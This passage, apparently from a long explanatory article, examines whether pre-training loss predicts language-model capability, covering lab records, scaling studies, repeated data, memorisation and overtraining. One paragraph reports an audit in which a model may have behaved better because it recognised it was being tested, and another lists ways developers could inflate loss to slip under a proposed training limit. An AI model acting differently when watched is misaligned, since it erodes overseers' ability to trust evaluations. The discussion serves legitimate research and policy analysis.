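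GPT-4.5 is the strongest counterexample to ranking models by loss alone. It predicted OpenAI's code clearly better than o3 did, yet its score is 9 to 12 points lower. But neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had o3's reasoning training, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores about 9 or 10 points higher. In these comparisons, loss gives the wrong order only when one model has had much more reinforcement learning than the other.

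Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception. Over the same period, Epoch AI's score for the models rose from 126 to 153. Most of that progress came from post-training and did not show up in the loss.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. The loss began to fall about seven times faster, but 机器之心 reports that the METR analysis found no comparable acceleration in the capability index. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with that finding. OpenAI's score rose by almost 8 points in the seven months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate of 13 to 14 points a year, and Epoch AI puts the long-run pace of the best reasoning models at 14 points a year. A point on the index may have become harder to gain, since equal steps on it don't necessarily represent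 equal improvements. Either way, a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability points.

According to Faisal, Kaplan says that a model's loss usually determines the minimum level of its abilities but not the maximum. A model with very low loss will usually have at least a certain level of ability after ordinary post-training, and heavier post-training may improve it much further.

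### Objections to the records

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. The proposal drew a lot of criticism, much of it relevant to whether loss measures quality at all.

Some objections concern tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any limit on loss per token. Boaz Barak, Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit replied that OpenAI had not yet made a specific proposal and that an adjustment would not be hard. The arithmetic of an adjustment does seem easy, since measuring loss in bits per byte removes most of the effect.

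The same problem could distort OpenAI's own curve. GPT-4o uses a newer tokenizer than GPT-4, with a vocabulary about twice as large, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, and the new model predicts the code as a whole equally well, its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. That increase of 0.05 nats is larger than two years of progress at the rate METR found before 2026, so it could hide a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

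OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve, with its long flat stretch and sudden drop, is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually difficult file raises all the losses and does little to change their order. A small sample from one company matters more if some models happen to suit that company's programming style.

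The choice of code as the test text matters too. Raschka expects some pre-training gains to come from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include in the training text. A developer who includes more will probably get a lower loss on held-out code, even if the model's knowledge of history or medicine stays the same or gets slightly worse. OpenAI's record doesn't show whether an improvement is limited to code or general.

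Kaplan names three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. The first two are that it leaves out reinforcement learning and that developers could easily make the number look worse without making the product worse. According to 机器之心, a developer could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pre-training, add a second objective to the next-token loss, train part of the model's ability with a method that does not use cross-entropy, such as text diffusion, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low pre-training loss, so a company loses almost nothing by raising it. To get a lower capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about how capable the product is.

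Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim answers that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though a developer could trivially sabotage its loss on one known dataset on purpose. The two agree that a limit on pre-training alone would not be enough. The exchange matters for judging models because a model's loss can rise without its quality falling, even when nobody intends to cheat. An honest team might change its learning-rate schedule for good reasons and end up with a higher loss.

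The third drawback is that developers who could not lower the pre-training loss any further would have a reason to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. The evidence includes an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models built on stronger bases behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

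Kaplan still describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The two companies disagree about using loss as a limit, but neither disputes that it fell as their models improved.

### Earlier studies across model sizes

Public research had found a similar relationship before the laboratories made their records public. In 2022, researchers examined saved checkpoints of OPT, Meta's family of open models, which have 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Perplexity strongly predicted the models' scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly did about equally well if their perplexities matched.

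The same researchers found that, early in training, models of every size gave more and more probability to sentences that were grammatical but made up. The small models stopped improving at that point, while the larger ones eventually learned to give such sentences less probability.

By 2024 another team had tested whether lower loss goes with better performance, using 12 datasets in different languages and formats. Models with the same pre-training loss performed the same, even if one was larger and the other had more training text. On some tasks, including MMLU, the models guessed at random until their loss fell below about 2.2 nats, a threshold that was the same for each of these tasks. They were already getting better at other tasks before they reached it. So a developer may see the loss fall for a long time with no change in the ability that matters, and then see that ability appear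 quickly. The team trained its own models on the same text with the same tokenizer, which removes several of the complications of comparing models from different companies.

A third group trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three different collections of text. From small training runs it predicted the held-out loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which is 32 times the Chinchilla ratio, and of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. The small runs took 300 times less computation. The group then related the loss L to the share of wrong answers, averaged over a set of tasks:

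average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The three constants ε, k and γ are fitted to the small models. When the loss is high, the last term is close to zero and the error stays near ε, roughly the error of a model that guesses. As the loss falls, the term grows and the error drops. The formula predicted the average error of the two large models well. That average covered 17 tasks on which small models already did clearly better than chance, so it left out tasks where the relationship between loss and error was not yet visible.

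*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares about 30 public models from many organisations. This is a harder test because the developers used different training text and tokenizers. The paper measures how well each model compresses recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, in bits per character, and compares the results with average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The relationship is close to linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area. Matching each kind of text to a related skill, such as code to programming, probably strengthened the correlation.

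Some researchers have since tried forecasting accuracy directly from the training budget, without using the loss. The usual method predicts the loss from the budget and then accuracy from the loss, so the errors of the two steps compound. In experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the direct method gave better forecasts, provided that the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed.

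### Single tasks, different data and different designs

An average over many tasks can follow the loss smoothly even when many of the individual tasks do not. In 2025, researchers reanalyzed the data from the 104 models, looking at each of 46 tasks separately. Performance improved regularly enough to predict a larger model's score on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, or showed no clear trend.

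The reanalysis also found that the choice of validation text could reverse a conclusion. Suppose one model was trained mostly on web pages and another on a mixture with a lot of code, and both get the same score on a test of common sense. The first model has the lower loss on held-out web pages, so the second seems to perform better at a given loss. If loss is measured on held-out code instead, the second model has the lower loss and the comparison reverses.

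In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another dataset or on a downstream task. The pre-training data determined the relationship, while model size, training settings and the tokenizer mattered much less. When the two losses are plotted against each other, models trained on the same data therefore tend to lie on one line, and the model with the lower loss can be expected to do better on the task. Models trained on different data lie on different lines, so a lower loss on one text may go with a worse result elsewhere.

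Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the model's architecture had little influence either. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura et al., 2025) reports an exception. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Developers can therefore add parameters without adding much computation per token. A model is sparser when it uses a smaller share of its experts for each token.

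Nakamura and colleagues trained families of mixture-of-experts models with the same training budgets. Adding experts lowered the loss and improved the models' recall of facts. But accuracy on mathematical word problems levelled off, and in some cases fell, while the loss was still improving. When two models had the same training loss, the one that used more computation for each token reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning nor more computation when answering removed the pattern.

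A plausible reason is that extra experts provide more room to store facts, which help predict a lot of ordinary text. Solving a problem in several steps may depend more on how much computation the network can do on each token. If so, the same reduction in loss can come from better memory or from better reasoning, and the loss doesn't show which. This limits the claim that models with equal loss perform equally, which held for models of one basic design. Sparse designs are now standard among the strongest models.

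*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng et al., 2025) most directly challenges the idea that lower loss goes with better performance. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same tasks. The variants differed in their pre-training, for example in the data or the training objective. When they used perplexity before fine-tuning to predict which of two variants would be better afterwards, the prediction was wrong more than 60% of the time.

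The perplexity of these models was wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, so it was misleading and not just uninformative. This may be partly because the models were trained on different objectives. A model that spent some of its training filling in gaps in the middle of a text has had less training in predicting the next token, so it will tend to have a higher perplexity, but filling in gaps may still help it on later tasks. Zeng and colleagues also built other indicators from pre-training measurements, and these cut the error rate by more than half.

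### Giving every model the same preparation

Some evidence supports the other side. In a method called train-before-test, researchers fine-tune every model on the same examples from a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. They compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks this way. With ordinary testing, the benchmarks ranked the models very differently, even when the benchmarks were meant to measure similar skills and the models came from one family. After the fine-tuning, the rankings largely agreed.

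Perplexity was also only weakly linked to task scores in ordinary testing. After every model had the same preparation, models with lower perplexity generally did better, even when the researchers measured perplexity before any fine-tuning. They conclude that perplexity reflects a model's potential, and that ordinary tests partly measure something else.

Benchmark performance also depends partly on familiarity with the test. One developer may include thousands of multiple-choice questions in the pre-training text, and another may include none. The first model will respond properly to a question with four options labelled A to D, while the second may not, even if it has learned the same information. A little training on the benchmark removes most of the first model's advantage.

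This fits the laboratory records quite well. GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal losses but very different amounts of reinforcement learning, so comparing the finished models mostly compares their post-training. The train-before-test result suggests that models with similar losses would perform more similarly after the same further training, although it comes from short fine-tuning on benchmarks rather than months of reinforcement learning. A developer choosing a base model will care about how well it performs after further training, while someone who wants to use a finished model will care about its current score.

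The result is harder to reconcile with that of Zeng and colleagues, who also fine-tuned all their models in the same way but found that those with lower perplexity tended to perform worse. However, the 61 models were public ones that varied widely in size and amount of training, whereas Zeng and colleagues' 50 variants all had a billion parameters and differed in the kinds of choice that can change perplexity and usefulness separately.

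### Why the range of models matters

A simple calculation shows how much the range alone can do. Suppose that a model's test score depends on its loss and on everything else that differs between models, such as the data mixture, the format of the training examples and luck. Among models of all sizes, differences in loss might account for a standard deviation of 20 points in the score, and everything else for 5 points. If the two are independent, the strength of the correlation is:

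r = 20 / √(20² + 5²) = 0.97

Now take a set of models of the same size from the same laboratory. Their losses are nearly equal, so differences in loss might account for only 1 point, while the other factors still account for 5:

r = 1 / √(1² + 5²) = 0.20

Loss has the same effect on the score in both sets. But if the values are normally distributed, the model with the lower loss is the better of two random models 92% of the time in the first set and 56% of the time in the second.

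| | Models of all sizes | Models of one size |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in scores due to loss | 20 points | 1 point |
| Spread due to everything else | 5 points | 5 points |
| Strength of correlation | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Lower loss picks the better model | 92% | 56% |

Most of the favourable evidence comes from comparing models that differ widely. The OPT checkpoints span a factor of more than 1,000 in model size, and OpenAI's record runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer choosing between two data mixtures or two late checkpoints is comparing models that are much more alike. A correlation of −0.95 across public models doesn't mean that a checkpoint with a loss of 2.01 is better than one with a loss of 2.02.

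The calculation only partly explains Zeng and colleagues' result. More noise would move the success rate of choosing by loss toward 50%, but would not take it below 40% over many comparisons. A rate that low requires some differences between models to both raise the loss and improve the fine-tuned model. Different training objectives could do this, as could training text that is harder to predict but more useful to learn from.

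### What correlations cannot show

Even a very strong correlation would not prove that lowering the loss makes a model better. When a company trains a larger model on more and better text, the loss falls and the model becomes more capable. Over the same years, the company also improves its reinforcement learning, instructions and tests, which raise the capability score without affecting the loss. Release date would rank the ten Claude models discussed above about as well as loss does, and would also put the three Sonnets in the right order, but a later date does not itself make a model more capable.

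The models in these comparisons are also a selected group. Companies usually release a model after its pre-training has gone well and its post-training has produced a good product. A base model that had an excellent loss but performed badly after fine-tuning would probably never be released. These comparisons could therefore make loss look more reliable than it is for a developer who also has to judge the failed models.

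The correlation between loss and performance in past models may not hold for new ways of lowering the loss. Past models mostly reached lower loss through more parameters, more fresh text and better algorithms. A developer who has run out of fresh text can also lower the training loss by training on the old text again, but few of the models compared here did so. Finding out whether this makes a model better requires an experiment that holds the model and the training budget fixed and changes only how often the text repeats.

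## Experiments with repeated data: overfitting and memorisation in pre-training

When text repeats, training loss can rank models in the wrong order. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens, but gave some less unique text and more epochs. The models with the least unique text had the lowest training loss and the highest held-out loss. The Chinchilla study could safely use training loss as its main measure because its text was fresh, but Muennighoff and colleagues had to switch to held-out loss.

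### What changes on later passes

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The committee met on Tuesday". A model learns from many similar sentences that a day of the week comes next. If it gives each day a probability of one seventh, its loss on the last word is 1.95 nats, and more knowledge of English would hardly lower that loss. But each further pass over the document raises the probability of "Tuesday". When that probability reaches 0.9, the training loss on the word has fallen to 0.11 nats.

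Now suppose the held-out text has similar sentences about other committees, with all seven days equally common, and the model can't tell them apart from the one it trained on. It still gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other six days. Its average loss on these words rises from the original 1.95 nats to 3.52.

In the early epochs the model is also still learning general patterns, so held-out loss falls along with training loss. Held-out loss flattens when the harm from learning accidental details cancels out the remaining gains, and then it rises. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a 100-epoch run with this pattern. Held-out loss reached its lowest point, 4.015, at epoch 16, then rose for the rest of the run and ended well above its level after the first epoch. This was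 an extreme case, with one-fortieth of the text that the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

Held-out loss starts to rise sooner when a model has less unique text per parameter. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. Held-out loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, but after fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of epochs stayed at about four. The kind of text also matters. A small model trained for 16 epochs on code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest held-out loss, while the same model trained on books showed no rise.

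A model can be poor even when its loss on text it has trained on is close to its loss on unseen text. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary epochs with a schedule that repeated each portion of the data several times in a row before moving to the next. The consecutive repeats nearly closed the gap between the two losses, but raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The gap probably shrank because the model had forgotten the earlier portions by the end of training, so it predicted them almost as badly as unseen text.

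### Repeating a small part of the data

Repeated data can substantially harm a model's performance even when most of the training text is new. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. When that sample was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

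The damage was greatest at a moderate number of repeats. The model can't memorise a larger sample that repeats only a few times. A tiny sample repeated thousands of times is easy to memorise but takes up little of the model's capacity. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks when the model can memorise the sample but needs much of its capacity to do so. In their runs, the peak came at about the point where training loss on the repeated sample approached zero.

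They also offer some rough arithmetic to explain why training would lead to such a poor result. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a model half that size has about 2.2. Perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its training text and becomes as bad as the smaller one on the rest, its average training loss is:

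0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so a training procedure that minimises the average will favour the worse model.

Repeated data also damaged models' ability to copy from earlier in the text more than average held-out loss showed. Language models often need this ability, for example to repeat a name. Hernandez and colleagues tested it by measuring the loss on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, pasted 11 times in a row. When repeats made up 3% of the training tokens, at the most harmful repeat count, the increase in held-out loss was equivalent to making the model at most 1.15 times smaller, while the increase on the copying test was equivalent to making it up to three times smaller. In the last three appearances of "Potters", a very simple one-layer model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability of more than 97% after "Pot", but one trained with repeats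 gave it less than 4%.

These models all trained on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had far more text per parameter than the large ones. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a modern model design and training lengths scaled to model size. As before, 10% of the training tokens came from a repeated sample, and the damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, it peaked at around 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens.

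The peak increases in held-out loss ranged from 1.0% to 4.2%. Because loss falls slowly with more computation, even a small increase can cancel a lot of training. The largest model's worst result matched what a run without repeats would reach with 67% of the computation, so a third of the training was in effect wasted, although only a tenth of it used repeated text. The 67% figure is uncertain because it was estimated from a curve fitted to six models.

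### The value of a repeated token

Repeating the whole dataset a few times does much less harm. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its held-out loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

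To describe such results, they estimate how many fresh tokens would be as useful as a given amount of repeated text. The estimate assumes that every repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the previous one. Adding up the repeats gives a geometric series, which they approximate as:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D′ is the effective amount of data, U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one). The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. A fit to 182 training runs gave R* = 15.387756, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

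For 100 billion unique tokens and 4 epochs, R is 3, and the effective data in billions of tokens is:

100 + 100 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = 373

At 40 epochs, R is 39:

100 + 100 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−39/15.39)) = 1,517

| | 4 epochs | 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 400 billion | 4,000 billion |
| Effective data | 373 billion | 1,517 billion |
| Average value of a repeated token | 0.91 | 0.36 |

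The fortieth epoch takes as much computation as the first but adds the equivalent of only 8 billion fresh tokens. Even with unlimited repeats, the effective data could not exceed 1,639 billion tokens. The paper's main text rounds R* to 15, which lowers the result for 40 epochs by about 2%.

The figure for 4 epochs agrees well with experiments, but the one for 40 is probably much too optimistic. The formula can't describe overfitting, because in it more repeats always help at least a little. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this. Before fitting the constant, they removed most of the runs in which repeats did harm, reasoning that a developer can stop training. They note that the formula greatly underestimates the loss of models trained for 44 epochs. Task scores also fell after many repeats. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, models with 2.8 billion parameters averaged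 20.9 after one epoch, 20.6 after four epochs on a quarter of the text, and 14.1 after 44 epochs on even less text.

Chai and Xiong avoided the assumption by measuring the value of repeated tokens directly. For each model size, they trained models for one epoch on different amounts of text, then found how much fresh text gave the same loss as a repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after only 4 or 5 epochs at ordinary training lengths, and after about 10 epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, this would happen after about 25 epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which is impossible under the older formula.

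Instead of discounting repeated tokens, Chai and Xiong add a penalty to the loss. With N parameters, U unique tokens and E epochs, the extra loss compared with fresh text, in bits per byte, is about:

0.0203 × ((E − 1) × N / U)^1.07

For a 20-billion-parameter model and 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives 0.012 after 4 epochs and 0.18 after 40. Both figures are extrapolations, since the formula comes from models with at most 361 million parameters, trained for at most 16 epochs. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay, a standard protection against overfitting, so runs that use it may tolerate more repetition.

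Developers already repeat some of their data. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), Olmo 3's developers limited repetition to between 4 and 7 passes for any one domain, and Microsoft's Phi-4 developers reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic text.

### Getting more from scarce text

Much of the harm from repetition comes from training settings that developers chose for fresh text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. With standard settings, too many epochs or too many parameters raised held-out loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each.

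The main remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight then stays large only if the training examples keep reinforcing it, so a pattern that recurs in many documents should survive better than an accidental detail from one. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best value for the two largest models was 3.2. When weight decay was tuned for each model size, larger models were always better. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) similarly found that a weight decay of 1.0 cuts the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

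Kim and colleagues improved the results further with ensembles, training several models separately on the same text and averaging their raw scores for each next token. Each model starts from different random weights and sees the text in a different order, so the models pick up different accidental details, which partly cancel out in the average. The table gives the best loss the team found with standard training and their estimates of the lowest loss each improved method could reach.

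| Method | Held-out loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger models | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 |

They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17, but this figure relies on extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models. An ensemble they trained, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text. Running several models for every token takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

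Large ensembles worked best when their members had trained for more epochs, and with less weight decay, than the model with the lowest loss on its own. Each member was therefore more overfit than that model. Yang and colleagues explain this sort of result with a simplified mathematical model in which the late rise in loss comes from errors that differ between models, so averaging reduces them. In their experiments, four ordinary models averaged together had a held-out loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width, for the same training budget.

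Held-out loss was a good guide to quality in Kim and colleagues' experiments. They chose their methods by loss alone and ran the benchmarks only at the end. Models with lower loss made fewer errors on average, and the best ensemble beat the best model without strong weight decay by 9% on three tests of basic science and common sense. They also continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained for several epochs, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens. Stronger weight decay did not help in this continued training.

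Another approach is to change the text slightly on each pass, as diffusion language models do by design. They are trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so different tokens are hidden each time a passage is repeated. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports training a billion-parameter diffusion model on 1 billion tokens for 480 epochs. The model scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage, compared with 41% for an ordinary left-to-right model. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 33% compared with 29%. Diffusion models also overfit eventually, and Ni and colleagues estimate that they need over 100 times as much training computation as left-to-right models to reach their best performance.

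Ordinary left-to-right models can get some of the same benefit. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second training objective, in which the model predicts the next token with parts of the preceding text hidden, and estimates that this is worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. Researchers disagree about how much of diffusion's advantage comes from hiding tokens. Ni and colleagues found that hiding tokens helped an ordinary model but left it well behind diffusion models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), however, reports nearly identical results for a diffusion model and a left-to-right model trained on diffusion-style input.

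### Better answers at a higher held-out loss

Ni and colleagues also found that the ordinary models often kept improving at tasks after their held-out loss had begun to rise. To find out why, they trained a billion-parameter model on 1.5 billion tokens for 64 epochs and tracked its loss on the correct and incorrect options in multiple-choice tests. Once the model began to overfit, its loss rose on both, but faster on the incorrect ones.

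Suppose the correct option in a multiple-choice question has a loss of 2.0 nats and a wrong one has a loss of 2.3. The model gives the correct option 1.35 times the probability of the wrong one. Later in training, the losses have risen to 2.6 and 3.4, but the correct option is now 2.23 times as probable as the wrong one. The model can therefore answer more questions correctly while its held-out loss gets worse.

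Ni and colleagues suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about some stretches of text, which raises the loss where its predictions are wrong. Overconfidence about unimportant tokens may do little harm when the model writes its own answer. The results from their code-writing models fit this explanation, since held-out loss rose early but test scores usually fell only later.

The held-out text came from a different collection than most of the training text, which could have been a simpler explanation for the rising loss. But the team saw the same widening gap between correct and incorrect options when both texts came from the same collection. They also trained models on text of low, medium and high quality. Task scores improved with quality, but the model trained on medium-quality text had the lowest held-out loss.

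Overfitting does eventually lower task scores. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* describes runs in which an ordinary model's held-out loss started to rise after about 10,000 training steps, and its task scores started to fall after about 30,000. This fits with Muennighoff and colleagues' poor scores after 44 epochs. It also makes Ni and colleagues' result easier to reconcile with Kim and colleagues', who compared different training methods, each tuned to give a low loss. Held-out loss seems to be good for choosing between such methods, but it can be misleading about when to stop a single run.

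### Grokking: improvement after the loss has settled

Task scores can also improve while the training loss on related text stays the same. Researchers first noticed this in 2022 in small models trained for many epochs on artificial problems. The models fitted their training examples early but learned to solve new ones only much later, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

A model can reach the same loss in different ways. It might predict the last number in "17 + 25 = 42" by memorising that sum or by adding the two numbers. The loss on this line could be close to zero either way, but only a model that adds can also solve 18 + 25. If training gradually replaces memorisation with addition, the loss on the original line will barely change.

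In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for the same effect in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that was trained on most of its text only once. They examined ten checkpoints and counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They gave each checkpoint light instruction training before testing it, then matched groups of training passages with similar test questions.

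In mathematics, one group of passages had settled by step 5,000, but the model did not answer the matching questions consistently until step 125,000. For another group, which settled at step 370,000, the delay was 485,000 steps. Passages that took longer to settle generally had longer delays.

Li and colleagues attribute the delay to changes in how the model processes text. During training, different passages came to follow more similar routes through OLMoE's experts, and the choice of experts became more consistent from one layer to the next, even though the loss on those passages had stopped changing. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was replacing details of single passages with methods it could use for many. Both measurements also correlated strongly with benchmark scores.

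The evidence for delayed improvement is less direct than in the small models. OLMoE kept training on new text, so it may have learned from later passages how to answer the questions, instead of reorganising what it had learned from earlier ones. Li and colleagues also focused on questions that the model eventually answered consistently, which guarantees an improvement at some point. Still, the loss on the early passages alone would not have shown that the model was getting better at mathematics.

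### How researchers measure memorisation

A model may have a low loss on a passage because it has memorised it, but a good model will also have a low loss on a predictable passage it has never seen. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by training models on random data, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement over guessing must come from memorisation. If a random sequence takes 1,000 bits to store without the model and 200 bits with its help, the model has memorised 800 bits of it.

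As the amount of random data grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. With ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached this capacity, then memorised less about particular passages and learned more general patterns. The study covered hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar method to another family of small transformers and finds a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure of 3.6 is not universal.

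Researchers can measure memorisation of real passages by comparing a model that trained on a passage with one that did not. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls the difference counterfactual memorisation. Retraining a large model for every passage would take too much compute, so researchers leave out whole groups of passages at once.

Another method, which takes less compute, is to plant known passages in the training text. *Hubble* (2025) gives a model the first 50 tokens of a planted passage, has it write the next 100, and compares these with the original. This detects only passages that the model can recite, so *Hubble* also uses a more sensitive test, which plants only one of two versions of a sentence with the same meaning. A model that has memorised nothing should assign the planted version the higher probability about half the time. The models did so more often than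 that after as few as four copies.

A model can memorise many passages without any visible change in its average held-out loss. For example, perfectly storing 10,000 passages of 100 tokens each, which would ordinarily have a loss of 2 nats per token, requires about 2.9 million bits. That is 0.08% of the capacity of a billion-parameter model at 3.6 bits per parameter, and less than 0.4% even at 0.8 bits, so almost all the capacity is still available for general patterns. The held-out text doesn't contain the passages, so memorising them doesn't directly affect the held-out loss either. Training loss barely changes, since a million tokens make up only a millionth of a trillion-token dataset.

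The same calculation gives a very different result for the model that Hernandez and colleagues damaged most. Storing its repeated sample of 100 million tokens would take about 290 million bits. That is 10% of an 800-million-parameter model's capacity by the higher estimate and 46% by the lower one. The comparison is crude, but it supports their suspicion that memorisation raises held-out loss only when it uses up a large share of the model's capacity.

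## Experiments with longer pre-training: better base models that fine-tune worse

After longer pre-training, a model can predict text better but perform worse once fine-tuned. This is called catastrophic overtraining, and it differs from overfitting because the text is mostly new to the model, held-out loss keeps falling, and the base model keeps getting better at tasks.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues named the effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its developers had published checkpoints from a pre-training run of 3 trillion tokens, about 150 times what the Chinchilla ratio recommends for a model of this size. The team fine-tuned several checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions with responses. For each checkpoint they tried seven learning rates (the learning rate sets how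 far each training step moves the weights) and kept the one that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a larger language model judges answers to instructions.

Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on every test. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pre-training brought no benefit after fine-tuning on this dataset. With a different instruction dataset, performance after fine-tuning also declined beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens of pre-training.

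Training the model to answer questions about images gave more mixed results. Checkpoints with more pre-training did better on the image questions but lost more of their previous abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the loss was so large that they ended up worse than checkpoints with less pre-training.

Springer and colleagues found no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, but 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. If the threshold depended on this ratio alone, a model of that size would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. The larger models might not decline with longer training, or they might not have trained for long enough to show it.

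The OLMo-1B result also comes from a single pre-training run. Springer and colleagues averaged over three fine-tuning runs, but that can't show whether a model from a second pre-training run would decline in the same way. And because the learning rate fell gradually during pre-training, the later checkpoints had not only processed more text than the earlier ones but had also most recently been trained with smaller steps.

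### A race between improvement and fragility

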